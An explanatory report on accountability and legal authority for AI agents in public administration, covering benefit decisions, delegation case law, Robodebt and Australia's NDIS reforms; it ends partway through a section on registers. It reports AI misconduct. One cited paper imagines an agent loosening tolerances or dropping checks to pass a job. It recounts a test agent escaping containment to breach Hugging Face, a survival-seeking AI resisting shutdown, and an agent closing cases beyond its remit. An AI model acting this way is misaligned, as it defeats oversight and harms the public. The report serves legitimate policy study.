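# AI Agents in Government and Critical Services: Authority, Records and Responsibility over Years

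## What government AI agents are and what accountability requires over years

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and acting through tools or other software, with limited supervision. An agent handling a benefit application could look up the applicant's records, request a missing document, check the evidence against the eligibility rules and enter a result in the payment system. Governments already use AI widely for drafting, searching and answering questions, and some now plan to let it carry out tasks as well.

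Public bodies have long-standing ways of answering for what their staff do. Ministers answer to parliaments, courts review decisions, and auditors examine accounts. These checks depend on somebody having made a decision and somebody being able to explain it later. AI agents make both doubtful, because no official directs an agent's individual steps, and the benefits, licences and infrastructure it affects usually last much longer than the software or the postings of the people in charge of it.

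### Rules, chatbots and agents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, set out its vocabulary in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Its summary of that work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them with some autonomy, use tools when a specific goal calls for it, and adapt when inputs or circumstances change. The OECD reserves the term "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it for long periods with very little human supervision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also counts a single agent as agentic AI, so two governments could describe the same software differently. Accountability depends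 more on the ability to act, which a single agent already has, than on the number of agents.

Benefit offices have automated decisions for decades with programs in which people wrote every rule. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) call these hand-coded systems and give the eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples. Such a program applies the same rules to every file. When these platforms failed, it was typically because programmers had coded a rule wrongly or distorted a policy when they turned it into software. An investigator can in principle find the faulty line, although thousands of interacting rules may be too many for anyone to follow.

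A chatbot answers questions with text, and the person who asked decides what to do with the answer. Most new chatbots run on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and is usually built by an outside company. New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to help business owners with local regulations. Rystrøm and colleagues recount that it wrongly suggested employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. An employer would have had to follow that advice before any worker lost money.

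An agent typically consists of the same kind of model with access to other software. The model works in a loop. It reads the state of the task, picks a next step, calls a tool to carry it out, reads the result and picks again. The Government of Canada uses meeting scheduling to illustrate four levels of autonomy. At the first level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitation. At the second, it drafts the invitation and waits for approval. At the third, it books the meeting from a general instruction, logs what it did and notifies the user. At the fourth, it watches for changes in people's calendars, reschedules within set limits and passes exceptions to a person.

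In practice, the difference between drafting and acting can be small. The Canadian guide includes a case study of a service agent whose job is to draft replies and route cases. In the ticketing system, some of these steps automatically mark a case as closed unless somebody has blocked that function. During a surge, the agent therefore starts closing cases, some clients receive incomplete service, and staff have to reopen the files. Nobody meant to give the agent the power to close cases, which came from a setting in the ticketing system.

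### Where governments use agents now

In *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), the OECD reported that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government. Of these, 31 use it for internal processes and 27 in public services. Germany and the United States did not take part in the survey. These figures cover AI of every kind, and the OECD's examples of live services mostly do not meet its definition of an agent. Iceland's government portal has a chatbot, Askur, that handles 90% of correspondence from citizens. Brazil's Alice continuously checks public purchasing for signs of fraud, error and inefficiency. In 2023 Alice analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits, covering contracts worth about €4.15 billion. Alice is closer to an agent than Askur because its findings trigger official action, but the OECD describes a system for analysis and does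 not suggest that Alice plans its own steps.

Projects that aim to take action are newer. The US government opened America.gov, an AI chatbot, on 29 September 2026. According to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026), the site draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility. It only gives information for now, but support for forms, applications and renewals is due to start in 2027.

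South Korea's science ministry has announced free AI agents for all citizens, Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*. Consortiums led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao would run the agents, and users could ask for reservations and payments by messaging app, phone call or text. The ministry scheduled a public test for October 2026 and a launch by the end of the year. Because these agents would act for the citizen, they would not exercise public power the way an agent that refuses a disability claim does. Estonia's Bürokratt is closer to the state. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model that can query the government's data systems. The long-term plan is for Bürokratt to co-ordinate the agents of different agencies.

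US figures show how hard it is to say more than this. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 federal inventory, 1,818 of them deployed or piloted. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still pilots or had not reached deployment. Global Government Forum puts growth over the year at 105% and Brookings at 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. Neither source counts agents separately. Elsewhere the public often has no such list. The OECD found open registers of government algorithms in only 6 of 36 countries.

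Officials from several governments have formed an OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government to study how governing with AI agents should work in practice. They introduced the group on 25 September 2026 in *Governing with agentic AI*. Its members come from different legal and administrative traditions and do not expect agents to develop identically in each country, but they agree that capabilities are advancing faster than the arrangements needed to keep agents safe and trustworthy.

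Academic research offers them little help so far. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 papers on AI from leading journals of public administration and digital government, drawn from the most cited for each year from 2019 to 2025. Fifty papers described the AI in too little detail to tell what kind it was. Nineteen dealt with "black-box" systems, whose learned logic even experts cannot usefully inspect and which typically produce a risk score or a yes-or-no answer. Eleven dealt with general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. None of the 91 studied an agent. This is partly because the review selected papers by citation count. Recent papers have had less time to gather citations, and agents of this kind only began to emerge in 2023. Newer or less cited studies of agents may well exist.

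The gap still matters because the older findings do not automatically apply to agents. An official can read a chatbot's answer before using it, but an agent may take a dozen steps across several databases before anyone looks, so it has to be supervised while it runs. Rystrøm and colleagues also found that 41% of the papers contained at least one conclusion broader than the systems studied could support, so general claims about "AI in government" call for care.

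### Accountability as a relationship

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085, William I required property holders in England to render a count of what they possessed. Today, authorities account to citizens instead. The term has also grown vague in ordinary political speech, where it can mean good government in general. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call officials to account. A ministry that describes its AI as "accountable" may mean only that it has the virtue, not that such an arrangement exists.

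In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is unfavourable. An actor can be one official or a whole agency. A forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The consequences range from fines and disciplinary measures to a resignation or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no power to punish anyone, but can publish findings that lead parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency.

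Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Some would be satisfied with reporting, justification and debate. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. The American inventory shows that this disagreement matters in practice. Federal agencies must describe the testing, monitoring and appeal procedures for AI that serves as the principal basis for high-impact decisions. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information in 2025. Agencies have a duty to report, but they are accountable for it in Bovens's sense only if someone can question them about the missing entries and impose consequences for the omission.

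Accountability is easy to confuse with responsibility, liability and transparency. Responsibility concerns whose task something is, and an official may be responsible for an agent for years without ever having to explain its conduct to anyone. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or repair it. A ministry can meet that duty by paying a settlement without anyone establishing why its agent refused a claim. Transparency means that information is open to view. Bovens regards it as an important precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. A complete public log of an agent's steps is of little use to a claimant if no court, auditor or appeal body reads it.

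### Why the agent cannot be the accountable actor

An organisation can be an actor even though it has no feelings and cannot go to prison, so those limits alone do not explain why an AI agent is excluded. An agent can also supply some of what a forum needs. Its log can list the records it opened and the tools it used, and it will produce reasons on request. Those reasons are weaker evidence than they look because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, a language model's account of a decision does not necessarily reflect its actual basis, and the persuasive tone can make the account seem more authoritative than it is.

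The larger obstacle is that an organisation has a budget, legal duties and leaders who can lose their posts, while an agent faces no comparable consequences. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives an example from scientific computing, in which an agent is told to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but that would hide the fault the scientists need to see. A human scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows beforehand that being caught could damage their career, and this affects their choice. Engineers can retrain the agent afterwards, restrict its tools or switch it off, but it has no career or professional standing to protect, and the sanctions fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability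 asymmetry".

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each action, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place, because people made the choices that enabled the agent to do this.

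Society does not expect an autopilot or a medical device to answer for itself. It regulates the manufacturer and holds the operator responsible, and perhaps an agent requires nothing more. DeBardeleben accepts most of this argument, but liability reaches the agent only through the organisation. The organisation must therefore turn liability into limits, approvals and preserved evidence before the agent acts, or liability will take effect only after the harm. In particular, the process that proposes an action should not be its sole approver and auditor.

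Another objection is that future AI systems might come to care about their own continued operation, so penalties could deter them. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible but doubts it would help, because a system that cared about its own survival would also have a reason to resist shutdown or hide its defects.

The argument is conceptual, and DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on human officials is often weak and not always fair. For public bodies, the conclusion holds even if fear of sanctions changes little behaviour, because a parliament or court needs someone who can appear before it, give reasons it can test, and bear the result. In its guide, the Government of Canada likewise places ultimate accountability with the designated human owner, even when the agent acts on its own within its approved permissions.

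### Duties that outlast people and software

Naming a human owner establishes who is responsible for an agent today. But accountability requires the actor to explain past conduct, sometimes long afterwards. The more time has passed, the less of the original arrangement remains.

Suppliers commonly retire a model within a year or two, and specialists may leave almost as quickly. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists, offers two-year terms. Budgets change more slowly, because American agencies start planning them about a year and a half before the financial year begins. Brookings warns that a pilot launched now may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. Contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave details of development. They therefore hold some of the knowledge of how those systems work, and the agency may lose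 it when the contract ends. The Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, urged agencies in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

Legal duties can last for decades. A disability award to a person of 25 may run for forty years, and a dispute about its first calculation may arise at any point. The ministry usually still exists then, and because an actor can be an organisation, it can still be called to account. But it can lose the people who knew why the agent had certain permissions, the records of what the agent did, and the model itself, and so be unable to explain what happened.

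In a hypothetical case, a national ministry uses an agent to process disability benefit claims. The agent reads each claim, fetches medical and earnings records, asks for missing documents and prepares or enters a decision, depending on its permissions at the time. It handles 2,000 cases per working day, which comes to 500,000 a year and five million over ten years. If 1% of them are decided wrongly, the ministry makes 20 mistakes per working day and 50,000 over the decade.

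Suppose also that the ministry replaces the model every eighteen months and that the supplier's contract runs for five years. The responsible official, the named person who answers for the agent, changes every two and a half years, and the minister changes every two. Late in the second year, the agent misreads a medical report and refuses a valid claim. The claimant discovers the mistake in the ninth year. By then the ministry is using its sixth model, from its second supplier, under its fourth responsible official and its fifth minister, and none of them was involved in the refusal.

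## Legal authority for decisions made by an agent

The ministry's agent, which wrongly refused a disability claim in its second year, may also have lacked the legal power to refuse any claim. A public body needs a legal basis for decisions that affect people's rights. If a statute gives a power to one person and another person or an agent uses it, a court can set the decision aside even if it was correct.

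Lawyers can check an agent's authority in four steps. They establish who holds the power under the statute, whether the holder may pass it on, whether a machine may exercise it, and whether the decision involves discretion, meaning a choice the statute leaves to the decision-maker's judgement. Technical access does not establish any of these points. In the Canadian case study, a software setting let the service agent close cases, although no official had authorised it to do so.

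### Who holds the power and who may use it

Statutes often name a minister as the decision-maker, but no minister could read 500,000 benefit claims a year. British law allows officials to make such decisions on the minister's behalf under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case. An official had requisitioned a factory for the Commissioners of Works, and the owners objected that the Commissioners had never considered the matter themselves. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection because ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". *Government Powers* (2020), a seminar by the barristers' chambers FTB, describes the official as the minister's alter ego. In constitutional terms the decision is the minister's own, so the minister has not delegated it in the strict legal sense and still answers to Parliament for it.

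The Carltona principle does not apply where a statute requires the minister to decide personally. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have considered the case personally, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. The principle rests largely on ministers having too many decisions to make personally, as Daly points out in *Escape from Carltona?*, and it is much weaker where a minister could realistically make them all.

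Sorting cases can also amount to deciding them. In *Davis* (2023), which Daly discusses in *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law*, the High Court of Australia considered a power to intervene in immigration cases. Only the minister could exercise this power, but ministerial instructions told officials to turn away requests that showed no "unique or exceptional circumstances". The court held that officials who applied this filter were in effect judging the public interest, which Parliament had reserved for the minister. An agent that decides which files a minister or official sees could create the same problem.

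In American law, Congress may give power to an agency only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, as *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) recounts. If the agency passes some of that power on, lawyers call it subdelegation. In *US Telecom Association v FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the Federal Communications Commission's decision to let state regulators settle part of a question about access to telephone networks that Congress had assigned to the Commission. The court presumed that an agency may subdelegate to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but to outsiders only if Congress has authorised it. Outsiders may still gather facts and give advice, but the court was concerned that letting them decide would blur lines of accountability.

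An AI agent fits neither category well. It works inside the agency but is not a subordinate officer, and it usually runs on a model that a private company trained. A court could treat it as a tool that staff use, and subdelegation would then hardly be an issue. Or the court could find that a supplier's product had taken over a decision that Congress gave to the agency. The 2004 judgment does not settle which view is correct, but it becomes harder to defend calling the agent a tool as it chooses more of its own steps.

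### Whether a machine may exercise the power

In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned government lawyers against assuming that an agent can be treated as one more official under Carltona. Sales thinks any public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to use AI to make decisions. Parliament rarely had automation in mind, even when it passed fairly recent statutes. Sales sees little difficulty where an official takes an active part in each case and uses AI as an aid. The doubt arises where the system decides individual cases alone, even if a person supervises the system as a whole.

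The Carltona doctrine lets officials take decisions in a minister's name because ministers face too many to take themselves. That is an argument for extending it to machines, which could relieve ministers of far more work than officials can. But ministers also answer to Parliament for choosing suitable officials, and those officials can explain themselves and face discipline. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, argues that the doctrine cannot manage the problems of algorithms taking decisions in a minister's name.

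The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, has added public-sector automated decisions to its work programme. According to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, the Commission considers it unresolved whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. New Zealand's justice minister asked for a similar review in April 2026. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) notes that the country has no overarching law on the subject.

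Even where the law allows a machine to act, a court may find that no decision was made. In 2014 the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter stating that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would clear a tax debt, including interest. Pintarich paid, but the office later demanded the interest. It said an official had entered details into a system that generated the letter from a template, and no official had decided to waive the interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter was only the expression. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the law should not depend on human mental processes when machines increasingly make decisions, and feared that officials could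 disown letters people had relied on.

If a court applied the majority's reasoning to the benefit agent, a refusal that no official had considered might not count as a decision, and the claim would remain open. An approval might not count either, which would leave a claimant who had already spent the money with little to rely on.

Australian legislators now specify in the statute whose decision it is when an automated system makes one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission bills, requires express legislative authority for any system that makes an administrative decision, and requires the bill to nominate a person, by position or title, with ultimate responsibility. The usual wording treats the machine's decision as made by that person. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher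 and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, reports that Australian statutes contained 46 such provisions by 2024. Parliament added them one at a time, many without any safeguards.

This wording removes the doubt that Pintarich created, because a decision exists and a court can review it. But the nominated person, such as the head of an agency, can be the legal author of thousands of decisions a day without having seen any of them, so the ministry still has to link each agent to an official who knows what it does.

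### Rules in Germany, France and the European Union

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in applying a legal term to the facts. Social benefits come under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case. Section 31a does not repeat the express bar on discretion, but it requires the authority to take account of relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would otherwise miss. An agent might therefore be allowed to decide some benefit claims that section 35a would exclude, but a claim that depended on a disputed medical report would give an obvious reason to involve an official.

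France lets public bodies take individual decisions solely by algorithm, provided they can explain the system. Its Constitutional Council upheld the law allowing this in June 2018, subject to several conditions. The decision must state that the administration used an algorithm, and the person affected can ask for its main characteristics. If the administration cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health records. The body in charge must also control the processing and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it reached the result. The Council therefore concluded that a decision may not be based solely on an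 algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

The French ruling prohibits systems that rewrite their own rules while they process claims, though people often read it as a ban on all machine learning. A typical language model does not change between updates, so it does not rewrite its rules in this way. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle to using one, because nobody can list the rules it applies. An agent that stores lessons from past cases and uses them in later ones comes closer to what the Council prohibited.

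Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the third exception. If the decision uses health data, the GDPR also requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22.

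Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it may still apply when an official approves whatever the machine proposes. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company might have had to answer under Article 22, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have made the decision. The case concerned credit, but a ministry whose officials almost always follow an agent's recommendation would be in a similar position.

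### Why discretion matters

Brennan and colleagues use two imaginary benefit laws to show what discretion adds. The first covers everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A person or a computer can check the list, and the computer is likely to be faster and at least as accurate. The second covers citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Someone has to judge what is likely to happen to a particular person, and two careful officials could disagree.

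Courts in common-law countries require an official with discretion to use it. An official may follow a policy, but must remain willing to listen to a case that does not fit. Lawyers call a refusal to listen fettering discretion, and it makes the decision unlawful. Sales thinks this rule may confine AI to assisting in discretionary decisions, for instance by flagging files for closer attention. Having an official merely approve the AI's output does not solve the problem, since English courts have found unlawful delegation where a Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

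Much of this law developed with rigid systems in mind, but a language model can read a claimant's letter and respond to circumstances that no programmer foresaw. Brennan and colleagues object that such systems rely on patterns in data and rarely assess individual circumstances with any nuance, though this objection may weaken because models are improving quickly. The legal difficulty would remain, because the statute gave the choice to an official, and imitating an official's judgement well does not transfer that authority to the agent. It is also harder to check that an agent stayed within a written policy when it can respond to every case differently.

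### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates decisions before settling their legal basis. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no AI agent. Its central method was to divide a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly across the fortnights of the year and compare the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. If the person did not explain the difference, the agency could treat the average as real income and demand money back.

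In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A casual worker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. The work then stops, and for the remaining 13 fortnights the worker truthfully reports earning nothing and receives the full A$500 each time.

The annual income is A$20,800, or A$800 when averaged over 26 fortnights. An income of A$800 would have reduced the fortnightly benefit by A$325, to A$175. The calculation shows an overpayment of A$325 in each of the 13 fortnights of unemployment, for a total debt of A$4,225, although the worker owes nothing. The method gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

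Social security law based entitlement on income in each fortnight. An annual average was not evidence of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, so the government had no proper basis for debts that relied only on averaging. It also expected people to disprove these debts, sometimes with payslips several years old.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not accord with the legislation. Early the next year, officials mentioned the need for legislative change in a briefing to the minister, but the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that none was needed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In 2018 an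 outside law firm advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft. The Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion in September 2019, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone that November.

Five people served as social services minister between Cabinet's approval of the scheme and the end of averaging. Each could have asked for the legal advice, but the scheme could continue without anyone doing so. The letters kept going out while officials treated the legal question as unresolved or settled, depending on whom they consulted.

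In 2021 Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement with people affected by the Robodebt scheme. Justice Murphy recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. One of the commission's 57 recommendations was to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services.

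The computers calculated the averages correctly, so the lesson for agents is more about legal authority than accuracy. A ministry could likewise test an agent thoroughly against its instructions and find no errors, even though the instructions were unlawful.

### Australia's unfinished reform

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. From April 2022, legislation required officials to consider individual circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment, but the computer system kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits* quotes the Ombudsman's finding that the system acted "without reflecting the need for a discretionary decision" and that the officials had not considered the matter either. Wong and Mitchell, in *Shadows of robodebt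 as welfare unlawfully cancelled*, put the number at 964 people up to July 2024. The figure of 1,009 apparently includes 45 people whose payments were cancelled under another section of the law.

An agency therefore has to check its authority again whenever the law changes, even if the software stays the same. The department suspended the penalties while it worked on the problem. In October 2026 it confirmed that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week, with changes to the IT system and better guidance for staff (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had corrected the earlier faults.

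Australia still lacks the general framework that the Royal Commission recommended. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead its development, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Consultations were continuing in September, when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill with a mandatory standard for all federal agencies. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes requirements for transparency, human override of high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reported that the government was unlikely to support the bill while developing its own rules.

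Disclosure is also poor. The country's information commissioner found that only four of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so, iTnews reported. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that their computer programs make with personal information (techpartner.news, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). This duty will help people learn that automation exists, but it does not give an agency authority to automate.

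Meanwhile, in August 2026, Parliament passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. The scheme's agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, many of them by computer, and wanted express authority for this automated processing. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the agency's chief executive may arrange in writing for computer programs to act under listed provisions, and the law treats the programs' actions as the chief executive's own. The minister can add provisions to the list through an instrument that Parliament may disallow.

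The law also allows programs to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and being satisfied that a requirement is met. The chief executive must first publish a standard operating procedure that works as a decision tree. It lists circumstances that each require a yes and others that each require a no. Every circumstance must be objective enough for a program to establish, and all other cases go to a person. These limits make the law less different from the German rule than it first appears. The memorandum's example of a case for a program is a cheap piece of equipment that appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Before making a procedure, the chief executive must publish the proposed text for seven days.

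Brennan and colleagues considered the original bill unprecedented in Australian law and asked Parliament to leave discretion to people, except in decisions that clearly benefit the person affected. They complained that every example then in the explanatory memorandum concerned a rejected claim, and they objected that the minister could extend automation to almost any part of the scheme. The published procedures answer some of this criticism because they move the judgement from the individual case to a rule that people can read and contest. But somebody still has to decide that a particular circumstance always justifies refusing a claim, and a mistake in that decision would affect every claimant in that position.

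The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program only does what a person could lawfully have done, but another weakness in the law is that failing to take those steps does not invalidate the program's decisions. The government wanted to protect thousands of daily payments from legal uncertainty. Courts can still review a decision on other grounds, but a claimant cannot overturn a refusal merely by proving that nobody tested the program properly.

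It is unclear how far this law would cover an AI agent. The circumstances must be objective enough for a computer program to establish, and language models can establish much more from documents than older software could. An agency might argue that a capable model can now determine "objectively" whether a doctor's letter describes a severe impairment. The memorandum weighs against that argument, since it leaves truly evaluative circumstances to people.

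### How much to delegate

One argument for wider delegation is that human officials are slow and inconsistent, and cannot compare each file with every earlier one. Sales accepts that automation could make decisions faster and, in some fields, more accurate, with a good audit trail and more equal treatment. A claimant who waits eight months for a hearing may be harmed by the delay, even if the hearing is fair. Written limits also let a ministry publish the exact conditions under which its system decides, which it can hardly do for the habits of several thousand officials.

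Caputo draws on administrative law to support limited delegation to AI, though the paper is about whether AI should help govern AI, for example by setting the risk thresholds at which a company tests its models. Legislatures have long given power to agencies that have more expertise than they do, even though those agencies may drift from their purpose. Caputo suggests using the same checks on AI: specific and limited grants of power, a duty to give the true reasons for a decision, public participation, and review by courts, which can examine the process even where they cannot judge the substance. Some decisions might be left entirely to people.

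The comparison between AI agents and government agencies holds well for limited grants of power. It is weaker for the reasons given for decisions, because a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its result, as Rystrøm and colleagues warned. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting models will eventually reveal more about them than anyone can know about a human agency. The comparison is also weaker because legislatures and courts cannot pressure an AI agent as they can an agency. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and it offers no test of when a benefit claim is suitable for delegation to an AI agent.

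The case for keeping decisions with people is partly that they can allow for unusual circumstances and partly that doing so shows respect for the person affected. Sales argues that a hearing gives the decision-maker useful information and lets the person experience being listened to by another human being. Australia's aged-care assessment tool shows what may go wrong when assessors cannot override a result. Human assessors collected the information, but the tool set the level of funding. iTnews reported that many people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower classification, and that the health department had 834 requests for internal review. These requests do not prove that the tool made errors, but the senators who passed a bill to restore professional judgement thought an override was necessary. Chaney complains that the government's eventual fix covers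 only results that are "clearly incorrect".

Consistency is valuable only if the rule is sound, as the harm caused by Robodebt showed. The decisions best suited to delegation are therefore those that follow from facts a program can check, apply rules that somebody has tested for legality, and are easy to reverse. Approvals are usually easier to reverse than refusals, but not always. If the agent wrongly approves a claim, the ministry may later demand repayment from a person who has already spent the money.

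### Gathering evidence, recommending and refusing

The benefit agent normally needs no special decision-making power to fetch medical and earnings records. Under the Australian disability memorandum, assistance alone does not require statutory authority, and the American court allowed even outsiders to gather facts. The ministry still needs a legal basis for opening the records. If the agent leaves out a relevant medical report, the official may fail to consider something the law requires, which can make the final decision unlawful.

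An agent's recommendation leaves the power with the official only if the official actually makes the decision. Sales would look for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant data. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a recommendation that officials follow almost automatically could itself count as the decision. The ministry should therefore record how often officials depart from the agent's advice. A very low rate might mean that the advice is good, so the ministry should also check whether officials open the files.

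A refusal needs the clearest authority. In many countries, an agent could issue a refusal that depends on a fixed fact, such as the applicant being below the minimum age, if a statute permits it. Australian officials are considering computer decisions on the disability scheme's age and residence requirements because these depend on fixed facts. The refusal in the second year depended instead on what a medical report showed about one person's condition. In France, the use of health data would be enough to rule out a decision made solely by algorithm. In Australia, a person would have to make the decision unless a published procedure covered the exact circumstances. British ministries could not safely assume that the Carltona principle covered such a refusal, and American agencies would have to show that the agent was only a tool.

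An engineer needs only a minute to switch a ministry's agent from preparing decisions to entering them, but the change means that the agent is legally making decisions instead of giving advice. Before the engineer changes the setting, a lawyer should confirm that the agent has the authority to decide and record the provision that grants it. If a claimant discovers nine years later that a refusal was a mistake, the ministry will need to know which setting was active on the day of the refusal.

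## Linking each agent to a responsible official and limited permissions

A statute may make a chief executive the legal author of an agent's decisions, but someone closer to the work still has to know what the agent does, decide which systems it can reach and switch it off when it goes wrong. A ministry needs an administrative record linking the agent to a responsible official, and technical controls linking each of the agent's actions to a permission someone granted. The agent can keep running after either link has broken.

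Many agencies are planning agents before they have these arrangements. In a survey of more than 200 technology executives at US federal agencies, 53% of agencies were exploring or planning pilots of agentic AI, and another 15% were introducing it or had done so. Respondents consistently complained of inadequate oversight policies, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026). ServiceNow, which sells AI agents, sponsored the survey.

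### Registering the agent and naming its owner

The official record of an agent begins with an entry in a register. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* sets out the mandatory requirements of the Australian government's AI policy. Federal agencies must keep a register of the AI uses the policy covers. Each agency names one or more accountable officials, who are responsible for carrying out the policy across the agency, and an accountable use case owner for each use. Agencies have 12 months from the policy's start to name the owners and create the register. Each owner assesses the likely effects of the AI, monitors it and repeats the assessment when necessary.

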